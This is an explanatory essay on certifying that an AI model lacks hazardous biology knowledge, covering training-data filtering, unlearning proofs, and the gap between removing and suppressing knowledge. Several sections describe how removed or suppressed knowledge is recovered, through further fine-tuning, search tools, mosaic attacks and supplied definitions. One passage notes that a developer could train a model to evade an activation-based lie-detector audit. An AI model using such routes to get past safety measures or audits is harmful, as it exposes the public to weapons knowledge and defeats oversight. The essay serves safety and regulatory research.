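# Should a Knowledge-Removal Certificate Cover the Model's Weights or the Whole Served System?

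## What would a knowledge-removal certificate say, and what could it be attached to?

A knowledge-removal certificate would be a formal statement that an AI model lacks a particular body of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Nobody appears to have issued one yet, but developers already make the claim it would certify. Some have justified publishing a model by pointing out that they kept dangerous material out of its training data, as the UK government's AI Security Institute noted in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). A regulator who wanted to rely on such a claim would first have to decide whether it covers only the model or the whole service built around it. Most people use a model through a service, in which a company has added instructions, search tools, filters and sometimes other models. The company can change any of these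 without changing the model.

### Weights and hazardous knowledge

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, of which there are usually billions. Even the fairly small research models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) had 6.9 billion each. The developer stores the weights as a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it or quickly compute a fingerprint from it, a string of characters that changes if even one of the numbers does. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so the file and its fingerprint stay the same however many questions the model answers.

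The weights file has no entry for smallpox that an engineer could find and delete, because training spreads what the model learns across numbers that nobody can read directly. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a large group of computer scientists and lawyers (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) list this first among their reasons for doubting that developers can remove chosen facts from a model the way they would delete a record from a database.

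It is also hard to say which knowledge is hazardous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts knowledge by how hazardous it is. Textbook facts, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell, are harmless, and a recipe for smallpox is at the other extreme. Expert material that a weapon builder would need along the way, such as laboratory protocols for reconstructing viruses, falls in between. The benchmark's questions cover this middle level because publishing questions about weapon recipes would help attackers. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model that doesn't know the precursors and components of a recipe probably doesn't know most of the recipe either.

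The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. One version of the paper by Li and colleagues gives the number of questions as 4,157, while the abstract hosted by Scale AI gives it as 3,668, so a certificate that cites a WMDP score would have to name the version. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would want, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may still be unable to put the facts together in the right order.

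Blind guessing scores 25 per cent on the biology questions, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46 per cent. A model that knew no virology could therefore score nearly twice the guessing rate. To correct for this, they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

### Filtering and unlearning

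Developers can try to remove knowledge after training, or before it by filtering dangerous documents out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered in two stages. First, a language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, and a simple program searched the whole training set for documents with two or more of those terms. Most documents had fewer than two and were kept. The rest went to a small AI model, trained on labelled examples, which judged whether each was about dangerous biology or only mentioned a pathogen. The filtering used less than one per cent of the computation that training did. The strictest variant skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word list caught, about 8.4 per cent of the main training documents.

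Filtering, however, can't remove knowledge from an existing model, so the developer would have to train a new one. Unlearning costs less. The developer adjusts the weights of a finished model so that it loses the unwanted knowledge and keeps the rest. The method that Li and colleagues introduced with their benchmark works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it reads. The method pushes the activations in a fixed direction when the text is hazardous and keeps the model close to its original state when the text is harmless.

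The field has an exact definition of success, though it fits a different problem. Call the training data D, the part to forget S, and the training procedure A, so that A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) is a model trained from scratch without S. Call the unlearning procedure U. Training involves chance (two runs on the same data give slightly different weights), so the definition compares probabilities. For every set R of possible weights, it demands that

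Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

and that the same inequality hold with the two procedures swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the unlearned model from one that never saw S. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for instance, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) that this definition describes "untraining", which undoes the effect of particular examples. If the model would have learned the same fact from other documents, then a perfectly untrained model still knows it, and by the definition it should. Removing a whole subject means matching a model that never saw any example of it, and in practice nobody may be able to list every example. A developer seeking a certificate could therefore prove that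 a hundred virology papers had no remaining effect at all on a model without showing whether the model had learned the same virology elsewhere.

### Removal and suppression

Knowledge removal here means making a model lack certain knowledge, while suppression means making it stop showing knowledge that its weights still hold. Bogen and colleagues draw nearly the same line, but they reserve "removal" for taking out the influence of training data, and they class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction. It uses "capability limitation" for changes to the weights or training that keep a model from possessing harmful knowledge, and "behavioral alignment" for methods that keep it from displaying dangerous capabilities.

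Some suppression is deliberate. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model trained to give hazardous answers only when its reply starts with a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. The software that runs the model writes the marker, and a user who types it into a question gets a refusal. The knowledge stays in the weights, so preventing hazardous answers depends on who controls the marker.

More often, the developer tries to remove knowledge but only suppresses it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that existing unlearning methods tend to hide hazardous knowledge, which is why a little further training brings it back. It proposes building detachable parts into the model, steering the hazardous knowledge into them, and removing them before release. In the paper's own tests, the trimmed model matched the best of nine unlearning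 methods and was the only one whose removal survived further training. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That figure is a worst case and doesn't show how badly unlearning usually fails.

An auditor who sees only a model's answers cannot easily tell whether a wrong answer comes from a model that never had the fact or from one that conceals it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) offers a test that checks the activations for signs that the model recognises the right answer. The test works on models that nobody has trained to evade it, which is a limitation because a developer who wants a certificate has a reason to do that training.

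Removal has its own weakness, because taking the obvious sources of something out of the training data does not guarantee that the model can't produce it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with permissive licences. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own photographs of things like Disney World, and the generator can draw a recognisable Mickey.

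### One request, from question to answer

The served system is everything that shapes the answer a user receives: the weights, the system prompt, the settings, the tools, search, the classifiers, the routing to other models and the rules about who gets access. Suppose a student asks a commercial AI service how laboratories rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence. Few services have every part described here, but one might handle the question as follows.

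1. An input classifier reads the question. A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that screens text and can block or reroute it. In the example that Bogen and colleagues use, it catches a request for the chemical formula of smallpox and the model never receives it. The student's question is a borderline case, and it passes.
2. The service places a system prompt in front of the question. This is text that the developer wrote and the user normally doesn't see, and it sets out how the model should behave. Developers use it to steer models away from unwanted subjects, with imprecise results.
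3. The service looks for relevant passages, perhaps in a document library or in files that the student uploaded, and adds them to the input. The model now has text in front of it that may never have been in its training data.
4. The model runs, under settings that the operator chose. These fix how much chance enters into its choice of words, how long it may reason before it answers and how much text it can take in.
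5. The model may produce a tool call in place of an answer, for example a query for a web search. The surrounding software carries out the search, adds the results to the input and runs the model again. This can happen many times for one question.
6. An output classifier reads the draft answer and either lets it through or stops it.
7. If either classifier objects, the service may refuse, or it may use a fallback, which means sending the question to a different, less capable model. The student may never learn which model wrote the answer.

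Which model answers can matter too. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer could serve an unlearned model to everyday users and the unrestricted original to approved ones, such as virologists and security professionals. Two people could then ask the same service the same question and get answers from different sets of weights.

None of these steps changes the model's weights, but steps 3 and 5 can reintroduce removed knowledge through the input. This is called in-context reintroduction, and it lets the model use knowledge it hasn't learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use knowledge supplied this way. Bogen and colleagues point out that information removed from the model may also remain in the system's classifiers, since an output filter must have learned what Spiderman looks like to block pictures of him. A filter for weapons biology would presumably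 need some knowledge of that subject too.

### The parts of a certificate

*Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines most of the terms that a knowledge-removal certificate would need. The certificate would have at least six parts.

The object is the thing that the requirements apply to. Under the standard, it can be a product, service, system, claim, or a combination of these, so either a weights file or a whole service could qualify. The claim is what the issuer asserts about the object, in this case which knowledge is missing and how thoroughly. The conditions are the circumstances in which the claim holds. The object and the conditions together make up the certificate's scope.

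In this vocabulary, only an independent third party can certify, so a developer's attestation to its own product is called a "declaration". The vocabulary also has terms for what may happen before a certificate expires: surveillance is repeated checking that keeps a statement valid, suspension restricts the statement for a time, and withdrawal revokes it.

The last and hardest part of the certificate is the evidence. Inspecting the weights is not enough, according to *Machine Unlearning* (2023), a survey of the field, because training with and without a given piece of data can produce identical weights. The evidence has to come from tests of what the model does or from records of how the developer made it. Records are open to tampering. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a later survey, notes that in one scheme based on training logs, the model's owner can alter steps in the log without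 retraining. Cryptography can help. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) sets out a protocol in which the company must prove mathematically that it carried out an agreed unlearning process and must let people check that it didn't put their data back afterwards. The Future of Life Institute, in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, wants a trusted system or third party to record and certify each step of training, since nobody can confirm a model's origins by repeating the training and comparing the result.

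All of these proofs concern data and procedure. Even a perfect record would show only that certain documents were absent from training, and the Mickey Mouse case shows that a model can still have the knowledge without them. Certifiers would therefore still need to test for hazardous knowledge, and those tests would have the weaknesses already seen in WMDP.

### Three scopes

A weights certificate makes a claim about one fixed weights file and nothing else. With an invented fingerprint, it might read:

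> The weights file with fingerprint 7c1e-a90f lacks the virology knowledge listed in Annex A.

The certificate's supporting tests would be closed-book, meaning that the model answers from its weights alone. The certificate would cover every exact copy of the file but no altered version. Even a compressed copy would count as altered, because it is a new file with a new fingerprint. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under 4-bit compression, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory.

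A configuration certificate makes a claim about one weights file used within a declared configuration. The configuration is the list of the served system's other choices, written down so that a change to any of them can be noticed. For example:

> The weights file with fingerprint 7c1e-a90f does not provide the virology knowledge listed in Annex A when it runs with the system prompt, settings, tools and classifiers declared in Annex B. Any change to Annex B ends this certificate.

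A service certificate makes a claim about what users can obtain from the whole served system, whatever happens inside it:

> Until 31 August 2027, no user of the Example Assistant service, under any type of account, can obtain from it the virology knowledge listed in Annex A.

The three sentences differ in time frame as well as in object. ISO and IEC distinguish verification, which confirms claims about past events or results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. The weights sentence can rest largely on verification, because the file will not change. The service sentence is mostly a forecast, because the operator may change the service at any time. The configuration sentence is also about future use, but it states the conditions under which it stops applying.

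### Whether anyone has issued one

By late 2026 no regulator, auditor or developer appears to have issued a certificate that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, or published a draft of one. The closest thing in name is the "certificate of unlearning" that Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, then at the bank NatWest and University College London, defined in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022). It is a set of claims, which an outsider could recompute, showing that a model contains sufficiently little information about a deleted part of its training data. They offered the definition as a starting point for others to improve. They thought test results alone were too weak and wanted auditors to have enough material, such as source code, to repeat the deletion. They left the required strength of the guarantee to outside judgement. Their certificate covers deleted data points, as in a privacy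 request, so it concerns untraining, whereas a certificate about weapons knowledge would concern unlearning.

*Lumos* (2025) proposes certifying the behaviour of language model systems against written specifications. One sample specification requires a model to refuse to give harmful answers throughout a three-turn conversation. The questions come from a network of seven about buying illegal drugs, and a separate judge scores each reply. A model could pass with all the relevant knowledge intact, since the specification requires only refusal.

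Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, was looking for state lawmakers to introduce a voluntary certification regime, and linked the effort to California's bill SB 813. Independent panels would test AI models and applications, and companies that proved they were following safety standards would gain some legal immunity. The wording covers both models and the products built on them, but the standards are general and don't specifically address removed knowledge.

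## If the weights are proven clean, what follows for the system built on them?

The strongest support for a weights certificate would be a mathematical proof. Since at least 2019, computer scientists have designed procedures that delete data from a trained model, with a proof that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model that never saw the data. The proof holds whatever the operator later builds around the model. However, it only shows that the service would behave almost the same with either model, and a model that never saw the data may still answer many questions about it if it can search the web.

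### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, called this property certified removal. It is essentially the (ε, δ) definition of successful unlearning from before. In shorter notation, let N be the weights from training without the forbidden data, and C the weights from training on everything and then running a removal procedure. For every set R of possible weights,

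Pr[C ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[N ∈ R] + δ

and the same holds with C and N swapped. The δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit on the ratio, e^ε, fails.

Guo and colleagues defined this for one deleted example at a time. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, extended it to any group of examples up to a fixed size. They also changed the comparison slightly, so that both models go through the removal procedure, one of them with an empty list of deletions. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) still uses the same pair of inequalities.

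Cleaned weights can be numerically close to the never-trained ones and still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a toy model that has one weight per training example, where each weight moves away from zero only if its example was in the training data. If a procedure shrinks a deleted example's weight to almost nothing, the model is very close to the never-trained one, but anyone who looks at that weight can still tell the example was there. Their method therefore adds random noise during training. When a deletion request arrives, the method makes one correction to the weights, calculated from the slope and curvature of the training error, and the noise hides the small error that remains. The worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so a given amount of noise can hide the error from only a limited number of them.

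Guo and colleagues proved their result for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features to choose between categories. Sekhari and colleagues covered convex problems, in which training can't get stuck at a misleading low point in the error. They showed that a model with d parameters and n training examples can lose up to roughly n/d^¼ examples and stay accurate, compared with roughly n/√d for methods taken directly from differential privacy, which limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. Ignoring constants, a model with a million parameters could lose about 3 per cent of its examples, compared with 0.1 per cent for the differential privacy methods.

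Training a language model isn't a convex problem, but *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the definition to neural networks, which include language models. Its version requires only that some suitable comparison procedure exist, so a certificate based on it would have to name the procedure. For language models, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its authors know of no approximate method, including their own, with a formal guarantee of removal. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), by the organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition, similarly notes that ε and δ are generally not known from theory for approximate methods. Developers can't easily add the guarantee afterwards, because the methods with proofs usually need a special training process from the start, as Bogen and colleagues explain. That requirement rules out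 existing models such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

Retraining from scratch without the data meets the definition with ε = δ = 0. *Position* (2025), a paper on unlearning and AI regulation, calls this exact unlearning. A developer who filters the documents out before training gets the same result, because the model is N. So the proof is available today for filtered models, but only for the documents the filter caught. It is mostly hypothetical for models that a developer unlearned after training.

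Even where a proof exists, it applies to the removal procedure, not to the single file that a weights certificate describes. C and N stand for whatever a run of the procedure might produce. Suppose one never-trained model in a million happened to know some protocol. At ε = 0.1, the removal procedure could then produce a model that knows it with a probability of up to about 1.1 in a million, plus δ. With δ = 0.001, a procedure could leave the model untouched in one run out of a thousand and still satisfy the definition, and an auditor couldn't tell from the proof whether the file came from such a run.

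### Why the proof survives further processing

Let f stand for everything the service does. It takes in a set of weights and returns what a user receives after asking a particular question. Assume for now that f involves no chance. Let E be any set of outcomes, for example all the answers that a virologist would mark as correct, and let R be the set of weights w for which f(w) falls in E. Then f(C) falls in E exactly when C falls in R, so

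Pr[f(C) ∈ E] = Pr[C ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[N ∈ R] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(N) ∈ E] + δ.

The same steps work with C and N swapped. If f involves chance, as when a model picks its words at random, we can draw all the random numbers first. For each draw, f is an ordinary function, so the inequality holds. Averaging both sides over the draws preserves the inequality, which completes the proof.

Differential privacy has the same result, called post-processing. It is general because f can be a single answer or a month of conversation. Sampling the same question a thousand times doesn't weaken the guarantee, since every answer depends on the same weights. Compressing the weights counts as processing too. So if an unlearned model recovers its lost knowledge under 4-bit compression, as *Forgetting That Sticks* reports for existing methods, and a never-trained model gains nothing from the same compression, the unlearning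 method can't have met the definition with a small ε.

The proof's one condition is that f must be the same for both models and must not depend on the randomness in training. A search index meets this condition even if it contains the papers that the developer deleted, because its contents are fixed. A service that keeps the original model, perhaps for approved virologists, may not meet it. The original and cleaned weights come from the same training run, so a process with access to both may extract information that it couldn't get from the cleaned weights alone.

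### What happens when the service adds search

Suppose that ε = 0.1, that δ is negligible, and that a model never trained on the removed material, working without search, guesses the answer to a four-option question about a viral protocol correctly 25 per cent of the time. The cleaned model is then right at most 25 × e^0.1, or about 27.6 per cent of the time, and the swapped inequality gives a minimum of 25 ÷ e^0.1, or about 22.6 per cent. As before, these are averages over the models the two procedures might produce, but a regulator would hope to see figures like these.

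Now the operator connects the service to a search tool that can find the protocol. Suppose, purely for illustration, that search lifts the never-trained model to 60 per cent. Search is part of f, so the proof still applies:

| | Never-trained model | Cleaned model, at least | Cleaned model, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 25% | 22.6% | 27.6% |
| With search | 60% | 54.3% | 66.3% |

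(Applying the same inequalities to wrong answers narrows the second range to between 55.8 and 63.8 per cent.)

The proof still holds, since the weights are the same, ε is still 0.1, and the cleaned system is still close to the never-trained one. But with the search tool, the never-trained system can now answer many of the questions, so the cleaned one can too, and it answers correctly about twice as often as before. A better removal method wouldn't help, because even with ε = 0 both systems would score exactly 60 per cent. The rise from 25 to 60 per cent is what matters for safety, and it depends on the search tool and on how well a model without the knowledge can use what it reads.

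The lower limit is also awkward. The definition requires a cleaned model to match a retrained one, without extra damage, so a cleaned model that did much worse than a never-trained one when given the protocol would violate it. Once search is available, the definition therefore guarantees that the cleaned model will be right at least 54.3 per cent of the time.

The proof establishes that, with search, the cleaned model can beat one never trained on the deleted data by a few points at most, so nearly all of its success must come from other sources. That would help a regulator judge whether the developer had done its job on the weights, but a regulator who wanted to know what a member of the public could learn from the service would still need the 60 figure.

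### The tiger and the zebra

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without probabilities. It concerns unlearning meant to prevent harmful behavior, not to protect privacy. It counts as knowledge anything available to the model, whether in the weights, in the input or in a source the model can look up, but unlearning can remove only what is in the weights. The paper calls reintroducing knowledge in context "ununlearning", whether the model lost that knowledge or never learned it.

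They divide knowledge into axioms, which are the basic facts, and theorems, which follow from them. Their example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger. Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose the developer forbids tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, and it is still allowed to know about cats. A user can then restore the concept by typing that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The developer could remove "striped" as well, but then the model could no longer recognise zebras.

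In their more realistic example, a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data. The adversary describes a substance with the right properties under another name, and a model that knows enough chemistry and can reason works out the rest.

Better unlearning would not fix this. By the standard definition, a model that never trained on the forbidden material is perfectly unlearned, so no method can do better. But that model can still read a definition of a tiger and reason about tigers, so even perfect unlearning does not prevent the behaviour. In the terms of the earlier proof, f here adds a sentence to the user's question.

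Bogen and colleagues describe two ways in which a user who can already define the forbidden thing could still benefit from the model. The user might have a recipe for a toxic molecule from another source and need the model to explain the parts they can't follow. Or the user might lack one harmless-looking detail, such as a single chemical reaction. Bogen and colleagues also give a privacy example in which the user supplies much less. A developer retrains a model without one person's records, and a user then types in that person's address and demographic details. The model has learned about many similar people, so it may infer the person's health correctly, although nobody gave it that information.

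The objection is weaker still when the service has search. In the bomb example, the adversary has to write the missing definition, but a search tool might fetch it for someone who couldn't have written it. How well this works probably depends on how much is missing. One sentence is enough to describe a tiger, but a laboratory protocol may run to many pages and assume skills that no document teaches. Shumailov and colleagues concede that models can't perfectly solve every task from a description.

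*UnUnlearning* shows by argument, without an experiment, that perfect unlearning doesn't rule out reintroduction, so it doesn't measure how often reintroduction works or for which subjects. Open-book tests can measure this, but Bogen and colleagues note that safety evaluations of unlearning often skip them, partly because the evaluations rely on multiple-choice questions such as those in WMDP, which leave no room for a user to supply information and reason with the model. In an early experiment, *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model only on the data it was allowed to keep, which the paper treats as a form of exact unlearning, didn't prevent reintroduction. The paper reports better results with its own method, which changes the model's activations so that the model tells the user it can't answer. That method is suppression in the sense used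 here. Suppression may have an advantage in this one respect, since a model trained to avoid a subject might avoid it wherever the information comes from, whereas a model that merely lacks the information can read it when it is supplied.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that unlearning needs to be paired with content filtering, the continuous screening of a model's inputs and outputs. They don't expect filtering to work perfectly, because whether a passage is dangerous often depends on its context, and an attacker can ask for harmless-looking pieces separately and assemble them afterwards (a "mosaic attack"). They also consider teaching the model that some knowledge is off limits, but this requires the developer to foresee the harmful uses, and a refusal can help an attacker by confirming which recipes are worth pursuing. Many of these filters would sit outside the weights file, so a certificate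 for the weights wouldn't cover them.

### A subject is not a list of documents

We have assumed so far that the developer knew exactly what to delete. Certified removal requires the developer to list the data, because N is defined as the model trained without it. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate why this is difficult with a dataset of shapes that has many circles but few stars. The developer deletes one star and two circles. A model retrained without them still recognises circles but fails on the deleted star. The developer has formally removed all three shapes, but the model has lost only one of the two concepts.

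An example's memorisation score is the difference that including it in training makes to the model's chance of getting it right. If the score is near zero, the correct way to untrain the example is to leave the model alone. Suppose 500 papers all describe the same laboratory method. Each paper on its own probably makes almost no difference, so a developer could prove the removal of any one of them without changing a single weight. To show that the method had been removed, the proof would have to cover all 500 at once, which is much harder. For models trained with differential privacy, Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the ε in the standard guarantee is multiplied by the number of records. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one paper becomes ε = 50 for 500 papers, and e^50 is about 5 × 10^21, so the bound excludes nothing.

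Listing every example that taught a model a concept may be impossible, and Triantafillou and colleagues add that for some general abilities such a list may not even make sense. Their example is edge detection in images, which a model could learn from almost any picture. Some skills used in weapons work, such as diagnosing a failed experiment, may be like this too.

Bogen and colleagues make the same point about chemistry. The formulas of toxic molecules can be derived from what a high school chemistry course teaches, but a developer who deleted the whole subject to prevent this would also delete much that students and doctors need. They note that some material, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, is dangerous in itself, and that a developer might well be able to remove it. But they think most of the risk comes from combinations of harmless or useful facts.

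This also affects the first row of the worked example. The 25 per cent was an assumption about what a never-trained model would know, not a result of the proof. If the developer's list missed half of the relevant documents, the never-trained model might be right 50 per cent of the time without any search. The cleaned model could then also score 50 per cent, and the proof would still hold.

### Three kinds of change

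The proof treated the whole service as one function, f. Splitting f into parts shows where a change can come from when the weights stay fixed. A model with weights w reads input x under settings s and produces the text M_w(x, s). Filters and access rules, G, then decide what reaches the user, who receives G(M_w(x, s)).

An operator who leaves w alone can change x, s or G. A changed input may contain new information, or it may only use different wording that leads the model to use information it already had. Sorting changes by their effect on the user's answer is therefore more useful, and it gives three kinds.

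| Kind of change | Typical examples | If the weights really lack the knowledge | If the weights only suppress it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds knowledge from outside | Web search, document libraries, uploaded files, room for longer inputs | The model gains about what a never-trained model would gain | The same gain, and the new text may also prompt the model to recall what it hid |
| Exposes what the weights still hold | Longer reasoning, repeated attempts, a new system prompt | Little comes out beyond what the model can work out from harmless facts | Hidden knowledge may come out |
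| Alters what is let through | A different classifier, looser access rules | The user sees more or less of what outside sources and reasoning supply | The user may also see more or less of the hidden knowledge |

The three kinds of change need different evidence. A proof of removal is mainly relevant to exposing changes, because it limits how much the deleted data can contribute under any settings, but it doesn't limit what search brings in. Filters can't create knowledge, but loosening one may let users reach knowledge that the model or its sources already had.

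When a change makes a service more dangerous, an auditor can often work out why by making the same change to a model never trained on the removed knowledge. Suppose that both models initially score 25 per cent. If search raises both scores to about 60, the knowledge came from outside. If longer reasoning raises the never-trained model's score to 27 and the unlearned model's to 45, the unlearned weights still held some of it. The second result also gives a minimum for ε of about 0.51, the natural logarithm of 45/27. A claim of ε = 0.1 would therefore be false if the scores held up over enough training runs to rule out luck. The drawback is that the test needs the retrained model that unlearning was supposed to make unnecessary.

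A single feature can belong to more than one kind. A system prompt usually only steers the model, but one that contains a laboratory manual adds knowledge. Longer reasoning may uncover suppressed facts, and it may also let the model derive a "theorem" from permitted "axioms", as in the tiger example. Fallback is the hardest to place because it begins when a classifier flags a question, which looks like a change to what is let through, but then another model with its own weights answers. If that model never went through the same removal, the service has added an outside source of knowledge that the first model's certificate doesn't cover.

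## How much removed knowledge comes back when the model can look things up?

The worked example assumed that search would raise a never-trained model's score from 25 to 60 per cent. To measure the real effect, researchers ask a model the same questions closed-book and then open-book, with a text containing the answer in its input, and compare the two scores. O'Brien and colleagues ran both tests on models that had never seen most of the dangerous biology, so they are a fair stand-in for the never-trained model.

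### Models that never read the material

The team trained several models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models had the same design and differed only in what the filters had removed from their training text. The last 50 billion tokens included extra instructional and specialist documents. The strictest filter removed 9.4 per cent of the documents in this last stage. A gentler version, which kept documents flagged by the word list if the small AI model cleared them, removed 5 per cent.

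O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it could answer half of the standard WMDP biology questions, then used the rest of their computing budget for filtered versions. They gave all the models two closed-book tests. One was the set of 868 multiple-choice questions that can't be guessed from the options. For the other, which had 1,076 questions, the researchers measured how likely each of the four answers was under the model, without showing them together, and counted the likeliest as its choice. This makes it harder to guess by comparing options.

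On the second test, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on exam questions in 53 subjects outside biology, on everyday physical reasoning, and on predicting the last word of a passage.

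The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. So by closed-book standards, there would have been good evidence for a weights certificate for one of these models.

### The same models with an abstract in front of them

For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Each question had to have one correct answer that an expert would know without help. It also had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models then answered the questions with and without the abstracts.

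The filtered models did well when given the abstract, as did the unfiltered one. Hundreds of millions of tokens of extra training had not taught the filtered models the subject, but one paragraph in the input was enough for them to answer a question about that paragraph.

The test is easy in two ways. The model always receives the right passage, whereas a real search tool may return the wrong page or none. Each question also needs only one fact from one paragraph, and a model that can pick out a fact may still be unable to follow a long procedure. However, the models were small and had no chatbot training, and O'Brien and colleagues say they are not competitive with other open models of similar size. A current commercial model would presumably understand the passages better.

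### Why circuit breaking held

The models with circuit breaking kept giving wrong answers even when given the abstract. Circuit breaking adds small sets of extra weights at several depths of the model (six, in this case). It trains them to leave the model's activations unchanged on harmless text and, on hazardous text, to turn the activations in a direction unrelated to the original one, which scrambles the model's processing of that text. Hazardous content triggers this effect whether it comes from the model's memory or from the user's input.

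Circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge, so further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, with no biology in it, quickly reversed the effect. The same training did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. Because each method resists an attack that defeats the other, O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining them. The combination still failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

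Some researchers regard the inability to read as a fault. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) points out that common unlearning methods penalise a model for anything tied to the forgotten facts, and that the penalty carries over to cases where a user supplies those facts. The proposed repair adds a third term to the quantity that training minimises:

J(w) = −λ_f L_f(S_f, w) + λ_r L_r(S_r, w) + λ_c C(S_f^ctx, w)

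Here w stands for the weights and the λs set how much each term counts. The first term raises the model's error on the facts to forget, S_f, and the second keeps its error low on the facts to retain, S_r. The third applies when the forgotten fact is in the input, and pulls the model's answers back towards the original model's. This may be right for someone who asked a company to delete their records, since the model can still discuss a document that the person chooses to upload. For weapons knowledge, a regulator wants the opposite. Two developers could both truthfully report that they had unlearned a subject, even though their models behave in opposite ways once search is on.

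Comparing closed-book and open-book scores can't settle whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed. A model that fails closed-book and passes open-book appears to lack the knowledge, and one that fails both appears to be suppressing it. But a developer who trained with that third term could produce the first pattern in a model that still holds the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for a model that lacks sensitive knowledge but can use documents it is given. A company could connect the model to a library of sensitive biology for approved users and serve it to everyone else without the library. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) instead suggests giving trusted users a separate, fully capable model, much as Li and colleagues did. Under the library approach, an approved virologist and a member of the public would use identical weights, so a weights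 certificate would be the same for both, although only the virologist could get the sensitive information.

### Search in place of a supplied passage

In practice a model has to find the passage itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*. They used unlearning to make small Qwen models forget either the contents of the *Harry Potter* books or facts about 100 famous people, then connected the models to web search and other retrieval tools. The figures below are for one common unlearning method, which trains the model away from its original answers. A higher score means the model gave more of the supposedly forgotten content.

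| Model and subject | Original | Unlearned | Original with tools | Unlearned with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, books | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B, famous people | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |

In the second and third rows, the unlearned model with tools gave more of the forgotten content than the original model did without them. Unlearning still made some difference, but tools reduced it by half or more. On the books, for instance, the gap between the original and unlearned versions of the larger model shrank from 7.7 points to 2. With three other unlearning methods, tools also raised the models' scores on the famous people above the original's 57.7, although for two of those methods the gap between the original and unlearned models didn't shrink. The unlearned models tended to call tools more often on the forgotten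 subjects, presumably because they couldn't recall the answers.

Wizards and celebrities are among the easiest subjects to find on the web, so these figures probably overstate how much specialist laboratory knowledge a search would return. But they fit the situation a weights certificate is meant for, when a developer releases a model and someone else decides which tools to attach.

Chen and colleagues tried to solve this problem with more training. They let the unlearned model practise with tools, and a separate AI model scored each attempt. A safe refusal earned 1 point, searching for the forbidden subject lost 0.5 even if nothing turned up, and revealing the answer lost 2. Other questions rewarded ordinary, helpful tool use so that the model wouldn't stop searching altogether. On the famous people the score with tools fell from 68.6 to 47.5, and on the books from 29.8 to 15.8 for the smaller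 model. Both are still above the unlearned model's score without tools. The training teaches the model a habit of not looking up the forbidden subjects, and Chen and colleagues accept that this habit may not carry over to tools the model never practised with.

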